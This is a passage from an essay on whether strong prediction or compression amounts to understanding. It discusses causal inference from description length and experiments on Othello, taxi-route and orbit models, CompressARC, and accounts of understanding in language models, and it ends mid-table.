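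The log also has to record which entries were interventions. If the engineer used a coin toss to decide whether to force the right lamp on or off in a tenth of the entries, and nobody marked those entries, the lamps would agree 86% of the time and all three explanations would be tied again.

If the data record which lamps were forced on or off, someone who knows the wiring can compress the data better than someone who doesn't, and this advantage grows as the machine gets more complicated. With ten lamps, there are 59,048 ways to force some or all of them on or off. A table of results would need an entry for each, whereas a wiring diagram of perhaps a dozen connections, with their failure rates, would predict them all. So when the data cover enough interventions, being able to explain the machine also helps to compress the data. The lamps are a counterexample to the claim that compressing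 *observations* is enough for understanding why something happens, but they leave open whether compressing observations and interventions together would be enough.

Language models learn from text, which is full of reports of interventions. People write about what they changed and what happened next, and they often state the cause outright. Most of us learned in much the same way that bacteria cause infections, by relying on experiments other people had done. So a model trained on text has more information about causes than someone who has only the original log.

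But a low average code length doesn't guarantee that the model used those reports. If one entry in a thousand described an intervention on the right lamp, getting the direction wrong would raise the average code length by only about 0.05%. We would learn more by measuring the code length of just the entries that depend on the direction, as with the murderer's name in a detective novel.

### Can description length reveal the cause?

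A more ambitious reply is that the compressor can infer causes from observations after all, because causal explanations tend to be shorter. In *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (2008), Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf develop this idea using Kolmogorov complexity. They first ask whether two objects are causally connected. If the shortest joint description of the objects is much shorter than their shortest separate descriptions combined, then one influenced the other or something influenced both.

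A similarity has to be complex to be evidence of a causal connection. If two people write down the same string of 1,000 bits, they seem to have copied, unless the string is something like the start of π in binary, which they could easily have chosen independently. The lamps' log has no such explanation. Joint compression saves 531 bits over 1,000 entries, so we can be confident that the lamps have some causal connection.

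To find the direction of causation, Janzing and Schölkopf compare two ways of splitting the joint distribution, one for each possible direction. Each split consists of the probabilities of the supposed cause and a mechanism that produces the effect. In their example, a two-valued variable shifts a bell curve. For instance, a heater might be on half the time, and the room might average 20 degrees when it is on and 16 when it is off, with some scatter around each average.

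1. If the heater affects the temperature, we need to describe a fair coin, the midpoint of 18 degrees, the shift of 2 degrees either way and the amount of scatter. At 20 bits for each of the three numbers, that takes about 60 bits.
2. If the temperature affects the heater, we first need a distribution of temperatures with two humps, which takes all three numbers. Then we need an S-shaped curve for the chance that the heater is on at each temperature. The curve requires the midpoint again, and a steepness that depends on the shift and the scatter. At 20 bits each, those two numbers bring the total to about 100 bits.

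The extra 40 bits come from a coincidence. If the temperature drove the heater, nothing would explain why the curve's midpoint and steepness fit the two humps so exactly. If either changed slightly, the joint distribution would no longer consist of two bell curves. Janzing and Schölkopf therefore reject a causal hypothesis unless the shortest description of the joint distribution splits into separate descriptions of its parts. *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (2023) restates their proposal as choosing the causal direction with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity.

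This is a good argument about heaters, but it doesn't settle which lamp drives the other. In either direction, the parts are a fair coin and a connection that fails 10% of the time, so the two totals are equal and neither explanation involves a coincidence. A slight change, such as having the left lamp on 70% of the time, would break the tie. The explanation on which the left lamp drives the right would then need two percentages, 70 and 90. The reverse explanation would need three, 66, 95.5 and 20.6, which fit together for no apparent reason. In practice the difference would be hard to see, since a log of 1,000 entries determines such percentages only to within a point or two.

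Exact symmetry may be rare, but Janzing and Schölkopf show that the method also fails for a process that follows the same rule at every step and has settled into a steady state. The weather record is like this if its rule is "same as yesterday". When we read the record backwards, the rule becomes "same as tomorrow", which is just as short and accurate. We know that Monday's weather influenced Tuesday's because we know which came first.

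The method also relies on an assumption that compression doesn't supply. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) explains that, for any two strings, describing $x$ and then $y$ given $x$ takes about as many bits as describing $y$ and then $x$ given $y$:

$$K(x) + K(y \mid x^*) \approx K(y) + K(x \mid y^*)$$

Here $x^*$ is the shortest program for $x$. In the heater example, an encoder who started with the temperatures could state the three numbers once and reuse them for the curve, which would eliminate the 40 extra bits. Those bits count against the backward explanation only if we require separate descriptions of its two parts. Janzing and Schölkopf have to postulate that causes and mechanisms are independent. That is reasonable for most heaters and rooms, but it is an assumption about how the world works, and we need it before we can infer the causal direction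 from the bits.

They also mention an advantage of getting the causal direction right, an idea they connect with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal mechanism stays the same when its inputs change. Suppose the left lamp drives the right one and is on half the time in January and 70% of the time in February. A person with the correct explanation has to change only one number between the months, while a person who thinks the right lamp drives the left has to change all three of their numbers. Observations made under different conditions can therefore partly substitute for an experiment, provided that whatever changed in February affected only the left lamp.

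### Epicycles that pay for themselves

Ancient astronomers predicted the planets' positions with epicycles, small circles whose centres travel round larger ones. Enough circles can reproduce almost any closed path as accurately as one likes. A theory like that can be very accurate but uninformative, because astronomers could have fitted it just as well to different planetary motions.

Deutsch (2016), in *The logic of experimental tests, particularly of Everettian quantum theory*, calls an explanation bad to the extent that someone could easily adapt it to account for anything. This is close to Weyl's complaint about laws of unlimited complexity, and the two-part description deals with it quite well. Each new circle needs a radius, a speed and a starting angle, which take about 60 bits in total at 20 bits each. On a catalogue of 1,000 positions, the circle has to save more than 0.06 bits per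 position to shorten the total description. Circles that only follow the observer's errors won't save that much on future catalogues.

But some circles do save that much, because a planet's real path differs from a single circle in regular ways. An astronomer who kept only those circles would have an accurate, compact theory and still couldn't say what keeps Mars moving. The explanation theorist can say that this astronomer has compressed the right data without understanding why the planets move as they do. A defender of compression will reply that there are shorter theories. Kepler's ellipses take fewer numbers than a set of circles, and Newton's law of gravitation also covers comets, tides and cannonballs. So once the data included enough other phenomena, the astronomer's failure to explain would show up as a theory longer than it needed to be.

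That reply is persuasive for epicycles, but it relies on the better explanation also being the shorter one. Deutsch quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg as saying that it "simply doesn't matter" whether we attribute our predictions to gravitational fields or to curved space and time, as long as they are right. If the two versions made the same predictions about every possible experiment, even interventions couldn't distinguish them the way they distinguished the explanations of the lamps. On the compression view, the only difference left would be their length. Deutsch thinks it matters which version is true, because he thinks the purpose of science is to explain reality. Someone who agrees needs to make accuracy a separate condition on understanding, as Wilkenfeld's definition does.

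### Understanding without causes

Wilkenfeld has a different answer to the claim that understanding requires knowing causes. He argues that causal information is probably not always sufficient for understanding. The gravity of Mars has some effect on him as he types, but it is irrelevant to almost anything one might want to understand about his paper. He also argues that causal information isn't necessary, because people understand mathematical theorems although nothing causes a necessary truth.

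The mathematical example works against accounts that mention only causes, but not against Grimm's, because he and several others treat causation as one kind of dependence. A theorem can depend on its assumptions, and a mathematician who understands it can often say which of them she could drop and what would go wrong if she did. On Grimm's account, the student who memorised the soundness proof doesn't understand it because he can't answer such questions, regardless of what he has compressed.

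Events seem to be a better case for causal accounts, so Wilkenfeld also considers the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. In some contexts, he says, the main thing to understand about it is its role in starting the First World War, which is an effect of the assassination rather than a cause. While writing the paper he couldn't remember who the Archduke was or who had killed him. He inferred from the war that the victim must have been important and the killers foreign, and found that he was right. (Ferdinand was heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and a Bosnian Serb shot him.)

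The assassination example shows that we can understand an event without knowing its causes. But knowing that the assassination started a war is still knowing a causal fact, and the direction of causation matters, as it did with the lamps. Someone who knew only that the assassination and the war went together, and thought the war might have led to the assassination, would understand neither very well. So the example supports Wilkenfeld's view no better than it supports the view that understanding involves dependence.

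He concedes that if "why" means "what caused it", only causal information can answer a "why" question. He compares this with an invented question, "schwhy", which asks how an event relates to apple carts and which only information about apple carts can answer. The comparison suggests that an interest in causes is just one special interest among many. That is hard to believe, because people who want to prevent a fire, treat an illness or repair an engine all need to know what depends on what, and they rarely need to know about apple carts.

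Wilkenfeld's definition can accommodate the lamp example, because it requires information of a kind that is useful in the context. When causes matter, someone who knows the wiring can generate that kind of information, and someone who has only compressed the lamps' log can't. The example does refute the view that the length of the compressed log alone determines how well a person understands the machine.

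### Inside the oracle

Deutsch stipulates that the oracle gives no explanations, but he doesn't describe how it makes its predictions. It predicts the result of any possible experiment, including one in which someone connects a battery to the right lamp, so it answers causal questions correctly. It could hardly do this with a stored list, which would be too large, as Block's table was, so it would have to compute the answers. To compute what a leaking valve does to a rocket, it would presumably need parts that represent the valve, the fuel and the heat and that affect one another as the real ones do. If so, it would contain much of what Grimm thinks we grasp when we understand.

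Deutsch's later paper gives some support to this reply. In a footnote that refers back to the oracle, he writes that "strictly explanationless predictions cannot exist", because a testable theory must at least explain why a particular experiment would test it, including which other factors could spoil the result. To test the lamps, for example, an engineer has to know that her battery isn't also feeding the left lamp by another route.

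The reply doesn't show that the oracle understands. It might work by tracking every particle in the rocket, in which case nothing in it would single out the valve, and the calculation would contain every cause of the explosion without distinguishing those that made a difference. Strevens would say that this falls short of an explanation. The physical world contains every cause in the same undifferentiated way, and nobody thinks that it understands rockets. (Nor does it compress anything, since the result of an experiment in the world isn't a description of the experiment.)

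Still, a system that can predict the launch can also predict the same launch with a different valve. Comparing the two predictions would show that the valve made the difference. A system that could choose this comparison itself and report the result would be giving an explanation. Deutsch's oracle never does this, because he stipulated that it only answers questions people ask it.

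## What strong predictors have been shown to learn

Sutskever's argument holds only if a network that keeps improving at prediction ends up representing whatever produced its data. Experiments can test whether this happens. The cleanest tests use a domain whose structure people know completely, such as a board game, a street map or the motion of planets. Researchers train a network from scratch to predict sequences from the domain, give it no other information, and then look for the structure inside the network or in how it handles new tasks.

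### A board worked out from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small Transformer on lists of moves, without ever giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary symbols, one for each square where a player can place a disc. They trained one version on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

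Predicting legal moves reliably requires tracking the colour of each disc on the board, which the lists don't include and which can change many times in a game. The top choice of the version trained on random games was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check that the network wasn't repeating games from its training data, Li and colleagues removed every training game that opened on the square C5, a quarter of the tree of possible games, and trained a new network. Its top choice was illegal 0.02% of the time.

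They then used probes to look for the board inside the network. A probe is a small, separate classifier that predicts some fact from a network's internal activity, in this case whether a square is empty, black or white. On the network trained on random games, the best probes got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the network's activity until the probe reported a different colour for one square. If the network relied on its internal board, its predictions should match the legal moves on the altered board. They did, with an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could reach. This is strong evidence that the network had learned the state of the game and was using it to predict moves.

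A complicated probe might compute part of the board state itself instead of reading it from the network, and simple linear probes did badly in the original experiments. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely removed that worry by showing that the network recorded whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. Linear probes could read this information easily, and simple vector arithmetic on its representation was enough to control the network's moves.

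Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates were between 2.8% and 6.2%. A person can learn the rules from a page, but the models still had single-move error rates between 7.6% and 16.6% after 2 million games.

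Yuan and Søgaard also report matching the models' internal representations to one another with up to 99% accuracy, without paired examples. They take this as a counterexample to Bender and Koller, since a model trained only on moves could identify positions on a board. That conclusion seems too strong, because Othello's starting position looks the same after a half turn or a reflection in either diagonal, so a complete record of random games fits four layouts of the board equally well. Identifying which corner is A1 requires information from outside the record.

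### Nearly perfect turns and an incoherent map

Othello shows that prediction can lead a network to learn a domain's structure, but not that it must. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains why good predictions can be misleading. It considers domains with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. It proves that a model has captured the structure of such a domain exactly if and only if, after every possible history, the model allows all the legal next steps and no others. A model that predicted perfectly what is legal would therefore have captured the structure, as Sutskever wants.

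"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" shows with a simple game that a program can predict almost perfectly without keeping track of anything. Players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each, and any column that isn't full is a legal choice. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. They represented the streets as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links, and turned each trip into an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained some models on shortest routes, some on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and some on random walks. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters. All of them chose a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest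 route for 97% of unseen pairs of origin and destination.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the models had a map by using pairs of different routes that led to the same intersection on the way to the same destination. Any continuation that is legal after one route is legal after the other, so a model with a map should accept the same continuations after both. They call this test "compression" because a driver who knows the map can forget how she got to an intersection and remember only where she is. They also occasionally replaced a model's chosen turn with another legal one to see what happened.

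| Model trained on | Pairs of routes treated alike | Legal trips, no detours | Legal trips, 1% chance of a detour per turn | Legal trips, 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Altered shortest routes | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Trips in the shortest-route data are about 40 symbols long, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of trips include one. The model's success rate fell by 30 points, which suggests that the model failed on almost every trip with a detour.

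The researchers also reconstructed a street map from 6,400 trips generated by the model trained on random walks. Some streets ran in impossible directions, and others would have needed flyovers. When the researchers added errors at the same rate to trips from the real map, the reconstructed map looked much more like Manhattan, so the error rate alone can't explain the false streets.

The data these models were trained on has a much shorter description than the models themselves. A list of all the links, with their end points, directions and lengths, takes less than 60 kilobytes. Together with a short route-finding program, it would predict every shortest route and handle any detour. The model trained on shortest routes has 89.3 million parameters, or about 180 megabytes at 2 bytes each. An ideal compressor would find the map, but training did not, even though the model's predictions were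 excellent.

Variety in the training data made a large difference. The model trained on random walks handled detours very well, even when half of its turns were replaced at random. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast when they tested Li's two Othello networks. The one trained on random games did well, but the one trained on championship games treated most pairs of openings that led to the same board as if they led to different boards, and it failed as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves on it. Expert players and taxi drivers taking the shortest route use only a small part of what the rules allow, so a model can predict their behaviour well without learning the rest.

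### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained to predict planetary orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn the Newtonian laws that explain them. They trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, recorded as 20 billion tokens. Its predictions of positions in new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation ($R^2 > 0.9999$).

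Scientists with a good theory can infer a lot from a little new data, so the researchers tested what the network would infer. They trained it further on a few examples of the force on a planet and had it predict the rest. For our solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and it predicted the others poorly. They then repeated the test on thousands of systems and searched for a short formula that matched the network's predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of one of the masses and didn't depend on distance. A simple method given the true positions, velocities and masses led to Newton's law every time.

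A planet's mass barely affects its own orbit, so the network couldn't have inferred it from the trajectory. To keep the test fair, the researchers included two true forces from each test system in the further training, which left only the distance to vary.

It is less clear how much this counts against the compression theory. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse, as Kepler described. Newton's law would have saved few bits on such data, because its great advantage is that it covers much more than orbits. A defender can say that the network compressed the data it received, and that a more general theory would have saved more bits on more varied data. But if so, a system can predict the planets almost perfectly without understanding why they move as they do, which is what Deutsch said about the formula for the astronomical archives. The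 network also did not even learn a consistent wrong theory, since its implied law changed from sample to sample.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the experiment's design was to blame. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn from the data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it had learned this only roughly. The best linear map from its representations of the symbols recovered the true coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without an accurate measure of distance, the network could hardly find a law that depends on it. In Liu and colleagues' own experiments with simple waves, when the number of bins doubled, a network needed about 2.2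 times as much data to learn an equally good spatial map.

They changed the setup by giving the network coordinates as ordinary numbers, training it on slightly noisy histories so that its small errors wouldn't build up, and letting it look back only a short way. They report that a network with a long history fits an ellipse through all the past points and continues the curve, while one with a very short history represents the force.

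Newton's law determines the next position from the last two if the time steps are small enough, so Liu and colleagues limited the network to a short history. This assumption is modest and very general, but the researchers supplied it rather than the network learning it from training to predict. Their result makes it likely that a Transformer can represent gravity, and shows that two networks can predict the same orbits with different internal structures.

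Vafa and colleagues also applied their 2025 test to Othello, and the results help explain how a network can track a board and still miss part of it. After further training on small sets of examples, the networks tended to give similar answers for different boards that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained one to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on the board it produced matched those on the real one. This is consistent with Li's probes, whose error rate of 1.7% is about one wrong square per board. Learning to predict moves also helped a Transformer learn to say which player had more discs. It reached 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4% for one that started from scratch.

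### The same picture from two networks

Networks can also produce the same correct output with very different internal organisation. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), by Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, compares pairs of small networks that draw the same image, such as a skull. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. The other learned to copy that image by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. Every unit in these networks computes its own picture, so the researchers could see how each network built up the final image.

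The bred networks built their images from meaningful parts, and changing one connection could alter a single feature, such as the skull's mouth. The conventionally trained networks produced the same images from disorganised fragments. Kumar and colleagues call this disorganised structure "fractured entangled representation" and suspect it also limits how well large models generalise and learn.

The two networks in a pair are equally good at the task, so no test of the output can distinguish them. The difference resembles the one between McDermott's original program, which stores each fact once, and the unrolled table. But drawing one image is a very unusual task. It doesn't reward a network for keeping the mouth separate from the rest of the skull, whereas drawing thousands of faces might. The extension to large models is a hypothesis that the single-image experiments suggest but don't test.

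### Puzzles solved by compression alone

The most direct evidence in favour of compression comes from ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's benchmark for how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to shrink a large object and give it the colour of some scattered dots.

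Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, built a system, CompressARC, that learns nothing before it meets a puzzle. They imagine writing the shortest program that prints the whole puzzle, including the missing grid, which the program may fill in any way it likes. By Occam's razor, the shortest program should fill it in correctly, since a program that has captured the rule can reuse it. Searching all programs is impossible, so they search a much smaller space:

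1. A network with 76,000 parameters starts from random values and turns random noise into a complete set of grids.
2. The system counts the bits needed to specify the noise, and the bits needed to correct the network's errors on the grids that the puzzle shows. The missing grid adds nothing to the count.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the network and the noise to reduce the total, over 2,000 steps that take about 20 minutes.
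4. The system outputs whatever the network has drawn in the missing grid.

CompressARC solved 20% of the benchmark's evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of its training puzzles. A conventional network, also trained on one puzzle at a time, solved 0.75% of the evaluation set. The work won third place among the paper awards in the 2025 ARC competition. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's technical report, calls the generalisation of such a compact network remarkable.

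One puzzle requires colouring boxes according to which side of the grid they are on. After training, 14 of the 18 parts of CompressARC's input held no information. The other four included the positions of the lines between the boxes and a table pairing each direction with a colour. A person would describe the rule in much the same terms. In this case, training to use fewer bits produced a short, readable description of the puzzle's structure.

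The network's design, which Liao and Gu describe as heavily engineered, also helped a lot, however. The network treats rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of a puzzle alike, and has special operations for things like shifting a pattern by one pixel. Liao and Gu used the training puzzles to improve this design, although the network never trained on them. The total the system minimises also leaves out the network's parameters. At 16 bits each, these would take about 1.2 million bits, while eight 20-by-20 grids in ten colours take only about 10,600. The system therefore finds a short description given a well-chosen network, which is a more limited achievement than finding a short program for the puzzle.

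CompressARC also isn't the best way to solve the puzzles. A brute-force search over hand-written rules had already reached 40% on a different set of ARC puzzles, and OpenAI's o3, a large model trained on data from the internet, scored 87.5%. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. But CompressARC's result is better evidence about compression than the high scores are, because it could have learned the rules only from the bit count and its design.

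### What compression favours

Better compression could still lead a system away from human understanding, if people keep distinctions that a good compressor would drop. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Chen Shani and colleagues, 2025) draws on classic psychology experiments in which people sorted things into categories and judged how typical each one was. Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. The researchers compared people's judgements with the vectors that language models use to represent the same words, and scored each set of categories on how few bits it needed and how much meaning it lost.

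The models' broad categories matched people's fairly well, but the models did much worse on finer distinctions, such as how typical an item is of its category. By the researchers' measure, the models compressed more efficiently than people did. People's categories seem to keep details that take more space to store but are useful in many situations.

If understanding were simply compression, this evidence would imply that the models understand birds better than people do, which is hard to accept. A defender can reply that people also use their categories for other purposes, such as predicting what a bird will do next, and that the extra detail in those categories would improve compression of that wider data. The study also looked at how models represent words, and those representations may not show distinctions that the models can draw when answering a question. Still, the study is evidence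 against measuring understanding by the number of bits saved on one set of data.

Compression may also not favour truth over falsehood. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested this with mathematical problems that each appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in some versions and followed a single false rule in others. Krestnikov originally reasoned that random errors take more bits to encode, because a model has to memorise each one, whereas a consistent false rule can be as short as the true one. A model under pressure to compress should therefore favour the truth over random errors but not over a consistent falsehood.

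He compared the probability a model gave the correct answer with the probability it gave all the wrong answers his error generator could have produced. A model that copied the frequencies in its training text would score exactly 50%.

| Size of model | Correct answer's share, random errors | Correct answer's share, one consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million parameters | 18.6% | 43.5% |
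| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters the correct answer beats random errors by a modest margin, but it does not beat the consistent rule at any size. The scores just below 50% in the last column are mainly due to the false answers being slightly shorter. When Krestnikov compared only answers of equal length, the scores ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%. The smallest models' low scores for random errors are partly due to a weakness of the measure, since small models assign some probability to answers that never occurred.

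The usual test of such preferences makes the effect look far larger. If half the training answers are correct and the rest are split equally among ten wrong ones, a model that copies frequencies gives the correct answer 50% and each wrong one 5%. The correct answer is then ten times as likely as any single wrong one, even though the model has no preference for the truth. When the correct answer was compared only with the one wrong answer in the training text, it had 77.6% of the probability at 86 million parameters.

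This problem invalidated Krestnikov's own evidence that compression is the mechanism. In one experiment he made a false rule longer by having it store 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers, which should have steadily strengthened the preference for the truth. It did on the usual measure, but on the corrected one the correct answer's share did not rise, at 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. A second experiment, which mixed several false rules, failed in the same way. He withdrew both as evidence and now treats compression as the motivation for the work, not as something it measured.

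His later experiments suggest that predictability matters more than length. In tests on models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, one visible digit of the problem determined which wrong answer appeared. The models could learn this pattern, and the correct answer's share fell to 43–45%, compared with 54–57% when the errors were random. The correct answer still outweighed the wrong answer that the pattern picked out. A learnable pattern also takes less space to store, so these results don't rule out compression as the cause.

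A compression theorist should expect the result for consistent errors. If half of a text follows a true rule and half a false one, a good compressor stores both rules and uses one bit per problem to record which one applies. Favouring the true rule would make its predictions slightly worse. A model that assigned the correct answer a probability of 59% when it appeared half the time would use about 0.024 bits more per problem than one that assigned it 50%. Truth helps to compress a text only to the extent that the text reflects it. This supports Wilkenfeld's decision to make accuracy a separate condition for understanding.

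The one exception is the false rule that stored a single number. It was also consistent, but the correct answer beat it at every size. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this, so his results don't show that models treat every consistent falsehood as equal to the truth.

### From small networks to frontier systems

Most of these networks are tiny by current standards and learned one narrow subject from scratch. Their size and narrowness hardly matter for the claim that prediction *forces* a system to learn domain structure, since a single strong predictor without the structure is a counterexample. The taxi models had more than enough capacity to store the map, which fits in 60 kilobytes. A defender of the claim has to say that they weren't yet good enough predictors. The theorem about legal next steps supports that reply in principle, but it requires a level of perfection that no language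 model reaches on ordinary text.

The small experiments are weaker evidence of what today's large models have learned. A frontier model is trained on street directions, but also on maps, descriptions of neighbourhoods and complaints about one-way systems. The contrast between random walks and shortest routes suggests that such variety helps. People write text for a purpose, so it resembles championship games more than random play, but their purposes vary so much that the comparison is loose.

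Frontier models are also trained on text that explains Newton's law of gravitation, so their ability to state and apply it doesn't show that a model can learn it by predicting observations. Likewise, if a model trained on lists of coordinates fails to learn the law, that doesn't show that a model trained on textbooks lacks it. Success on new puzzles is similarly hard to attribute to prediction alone, because developers also train models with rewards for correct solutions.

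Model size also complicates the comparison, because an ability missing in a small model could be present in a large one. On Krestnikov's main data, a preference for correct answers over random errors appeared in models with 86 million parameters but not in smaller ones. His result for consistent errors was stable from 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters, which gives some reason to expect it to hold in larger models, but he makes no claims about commercial models.

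The few tests on large language models have given results similar to those on small ones. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues gave eight models seating puzzles with three people and three chairs. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers for each set about which further clues were possible. It passed this version of the compression test only 21% of the time. The best model on that test, with 110 billion parameters, passed 53% of the time.

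In the 2025 orbit study, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the remaining forces. Most of their answers were poor. However, the test covered only five solar systems, and the prompt called the forces "outcomes", so the models had to infer from the numbers that gravity was involved. A physicist shown the same ten numbers might also need a hint. All three models are at least a year old and stronger ones have replaced them, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The results do show that a model can solve a task without having a coherent picture of it, even when it was trained on text about almost everything.

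## When to say that a strong predictor understands

The taxi model trained on shortest routes gave excellent directions but did badly when it had to take detours. People could agree on both facts and still disagree about whether the model understood the streets, so it helps to ask what we use the word "understand" for.

Queloz and Beckmann propose that we use the concept of understanding to find people whose competence will last. A patient can't watch a doctor treat hundreds of other people before deciding whether to follow her advice, and a record of routine cases wouldn't show him how she would handle an unusual one. But he can ask why she chose this drug or what she would do if it failed, and quickly find out whether she sees how causes, symptoms and treatments are connected. Saying that she understands medicine therefore tells other people that they can rely on her in cases nobody has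 seen yet, and that she may be worth learning from.

Some philosophers would rather talk directly about competence. Robert Brandom thinks a student comes to understand mathematics simply by mastering its moves, and Philipp Koralus thinks competence is the part of understanding worth caring about. Queloz and Beckmann reply that competence is about what someone succeeds in doing, and that understanding is only one possible source of it. Achilles wins fights largely because he is strong and fast, while Kepler predicts the planets' positions because he has grasped the shape of their orbits. Two students can also get the same marks for different reasons, and the difference may show only when the questions change.

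Since nobody can see a mental model directly, people look for signs of one. Queloz and Beckmann list five:

- explaining something briefly by stating the principle behind it;
- predicting new data accurately;
- solving hard problems unlike any seen before;
- answering questions about what would happen if things were different;
- making errors that follow a pattern, as a physicist does who applies Newton's laws to very fast particles.

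These signs are fallible. Queloz and Beckmann say they work because it is difficult, "at least for human agents", to show all of them consistently without the mental model. Whether that holds for machines is an empirical question.

In 2019 the philosopher Michael Hannon proposed that the point of the concept is to pick out good explainers. Queloz and Beckmann reverse the order. On their view the concept picks out people with lasting competence, and explaining well is one sign of it, as well as the means by which it spreads. A brilliant mathematician whose lectures nobody can follow seems to favour their version, since we don't hesitate to say that she understands her subject. (Hannon could answer that she can still explain it to her colleagues.)

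The two proposals differ more over language models, because these models explain things fluently. If the concept of understanding exists to find good explainers, a chatbot that explains photosynthesis clearly and correctly has much of what we are looking for. If it exists to find lasting competence, the explanation counts only as far as it predicts how well the chatbot will answer other questions about photosynthesis.

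### Three standards

We could judge whether a predictor understands by its behaviour alone. A stricter standard would also require the right kind of internal organisation, and the strictest would require the kind of understanding people prize, which its owner can state and teach. Addition modulo 113, the task in the grokking experiments, shows how much these standards differ.

A list of all 12,769 sums takes up about 11 kilobytes. A program that looked up its answers in this list would never make a mistake, so it would pass any test of behaviour on this task. The argument that a lookup table would be too big to build works against Block's machine, but not when the domain is this small.

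Requiring the right internal organisation excludes the list. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, sets out one version of this standard. On his account a system understands some property of a target if it meets four conditions:

1. It contains a model that represents some aspect of the target well enough for the purpose.
2. The model tracks the property without memorising it.
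3. Fixed rules, which he calls bridge principles, connect the parts of the model to the parts of the target. In a language model these include the rules that turn text into tokens and scores into answers.
4. The system itself can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

The last condition stops researchers from crediting a system with their own analysis. If they train a probe to read a board position from a network's activity, the probe's output is evidence of what the network represents, but the ability to report the board belongs to the probe. Freeborn still credits the Othello network with understanding the game, because the network uses its internal board to choose moves. He calls the network that learned to do modular addition by rotating angles an especially clear case.

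His account deliberately doesn't require the system to know what causes what. He leaves causal understanding, which is a stronger kind, for others to develop. On this account, someone who could reliably predict one lamp from the other would understand something about the lamps, even without knowing which one controls the other.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, apply a similar standard to language models, using studies of the models' inner workings. They distinguish three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding when it represents different appearances of the same thing in one way. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects such representations into facts, or updates them as things change. It has principled understanding when it replaces memorised cases with a compact mechanism that generates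 them.

One example of a concept inside a model comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, released in 2024. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity that appeared when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in many languages and also in pictures. It reached its highest levels only for that bridge, so it wasn't a general pattern for bridges or landmarks. When the researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge. This showed that the pattern influenced what the model wrote and didn't merely accompany the topic.

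The same studies also found less impressive mechanisms. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the total is about 92 while others work out the last digit, and together they produce 95. No single part of the network carries out the addition. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix", in which sound methods, shortcuts and memorised answers all run at once.

Neither kind of mechanism has to resemble what people want from an expert, which is a principle they can hear, check and learn. The table shows how all three standards apply to addition.

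| System | Behaviour | Internal organisation | Can it state and teach the method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored list of all 12,769 sums | Always right | No general method | No |
| Small network that learned the rotation method | Right on almost every pair | A compact general method | No |
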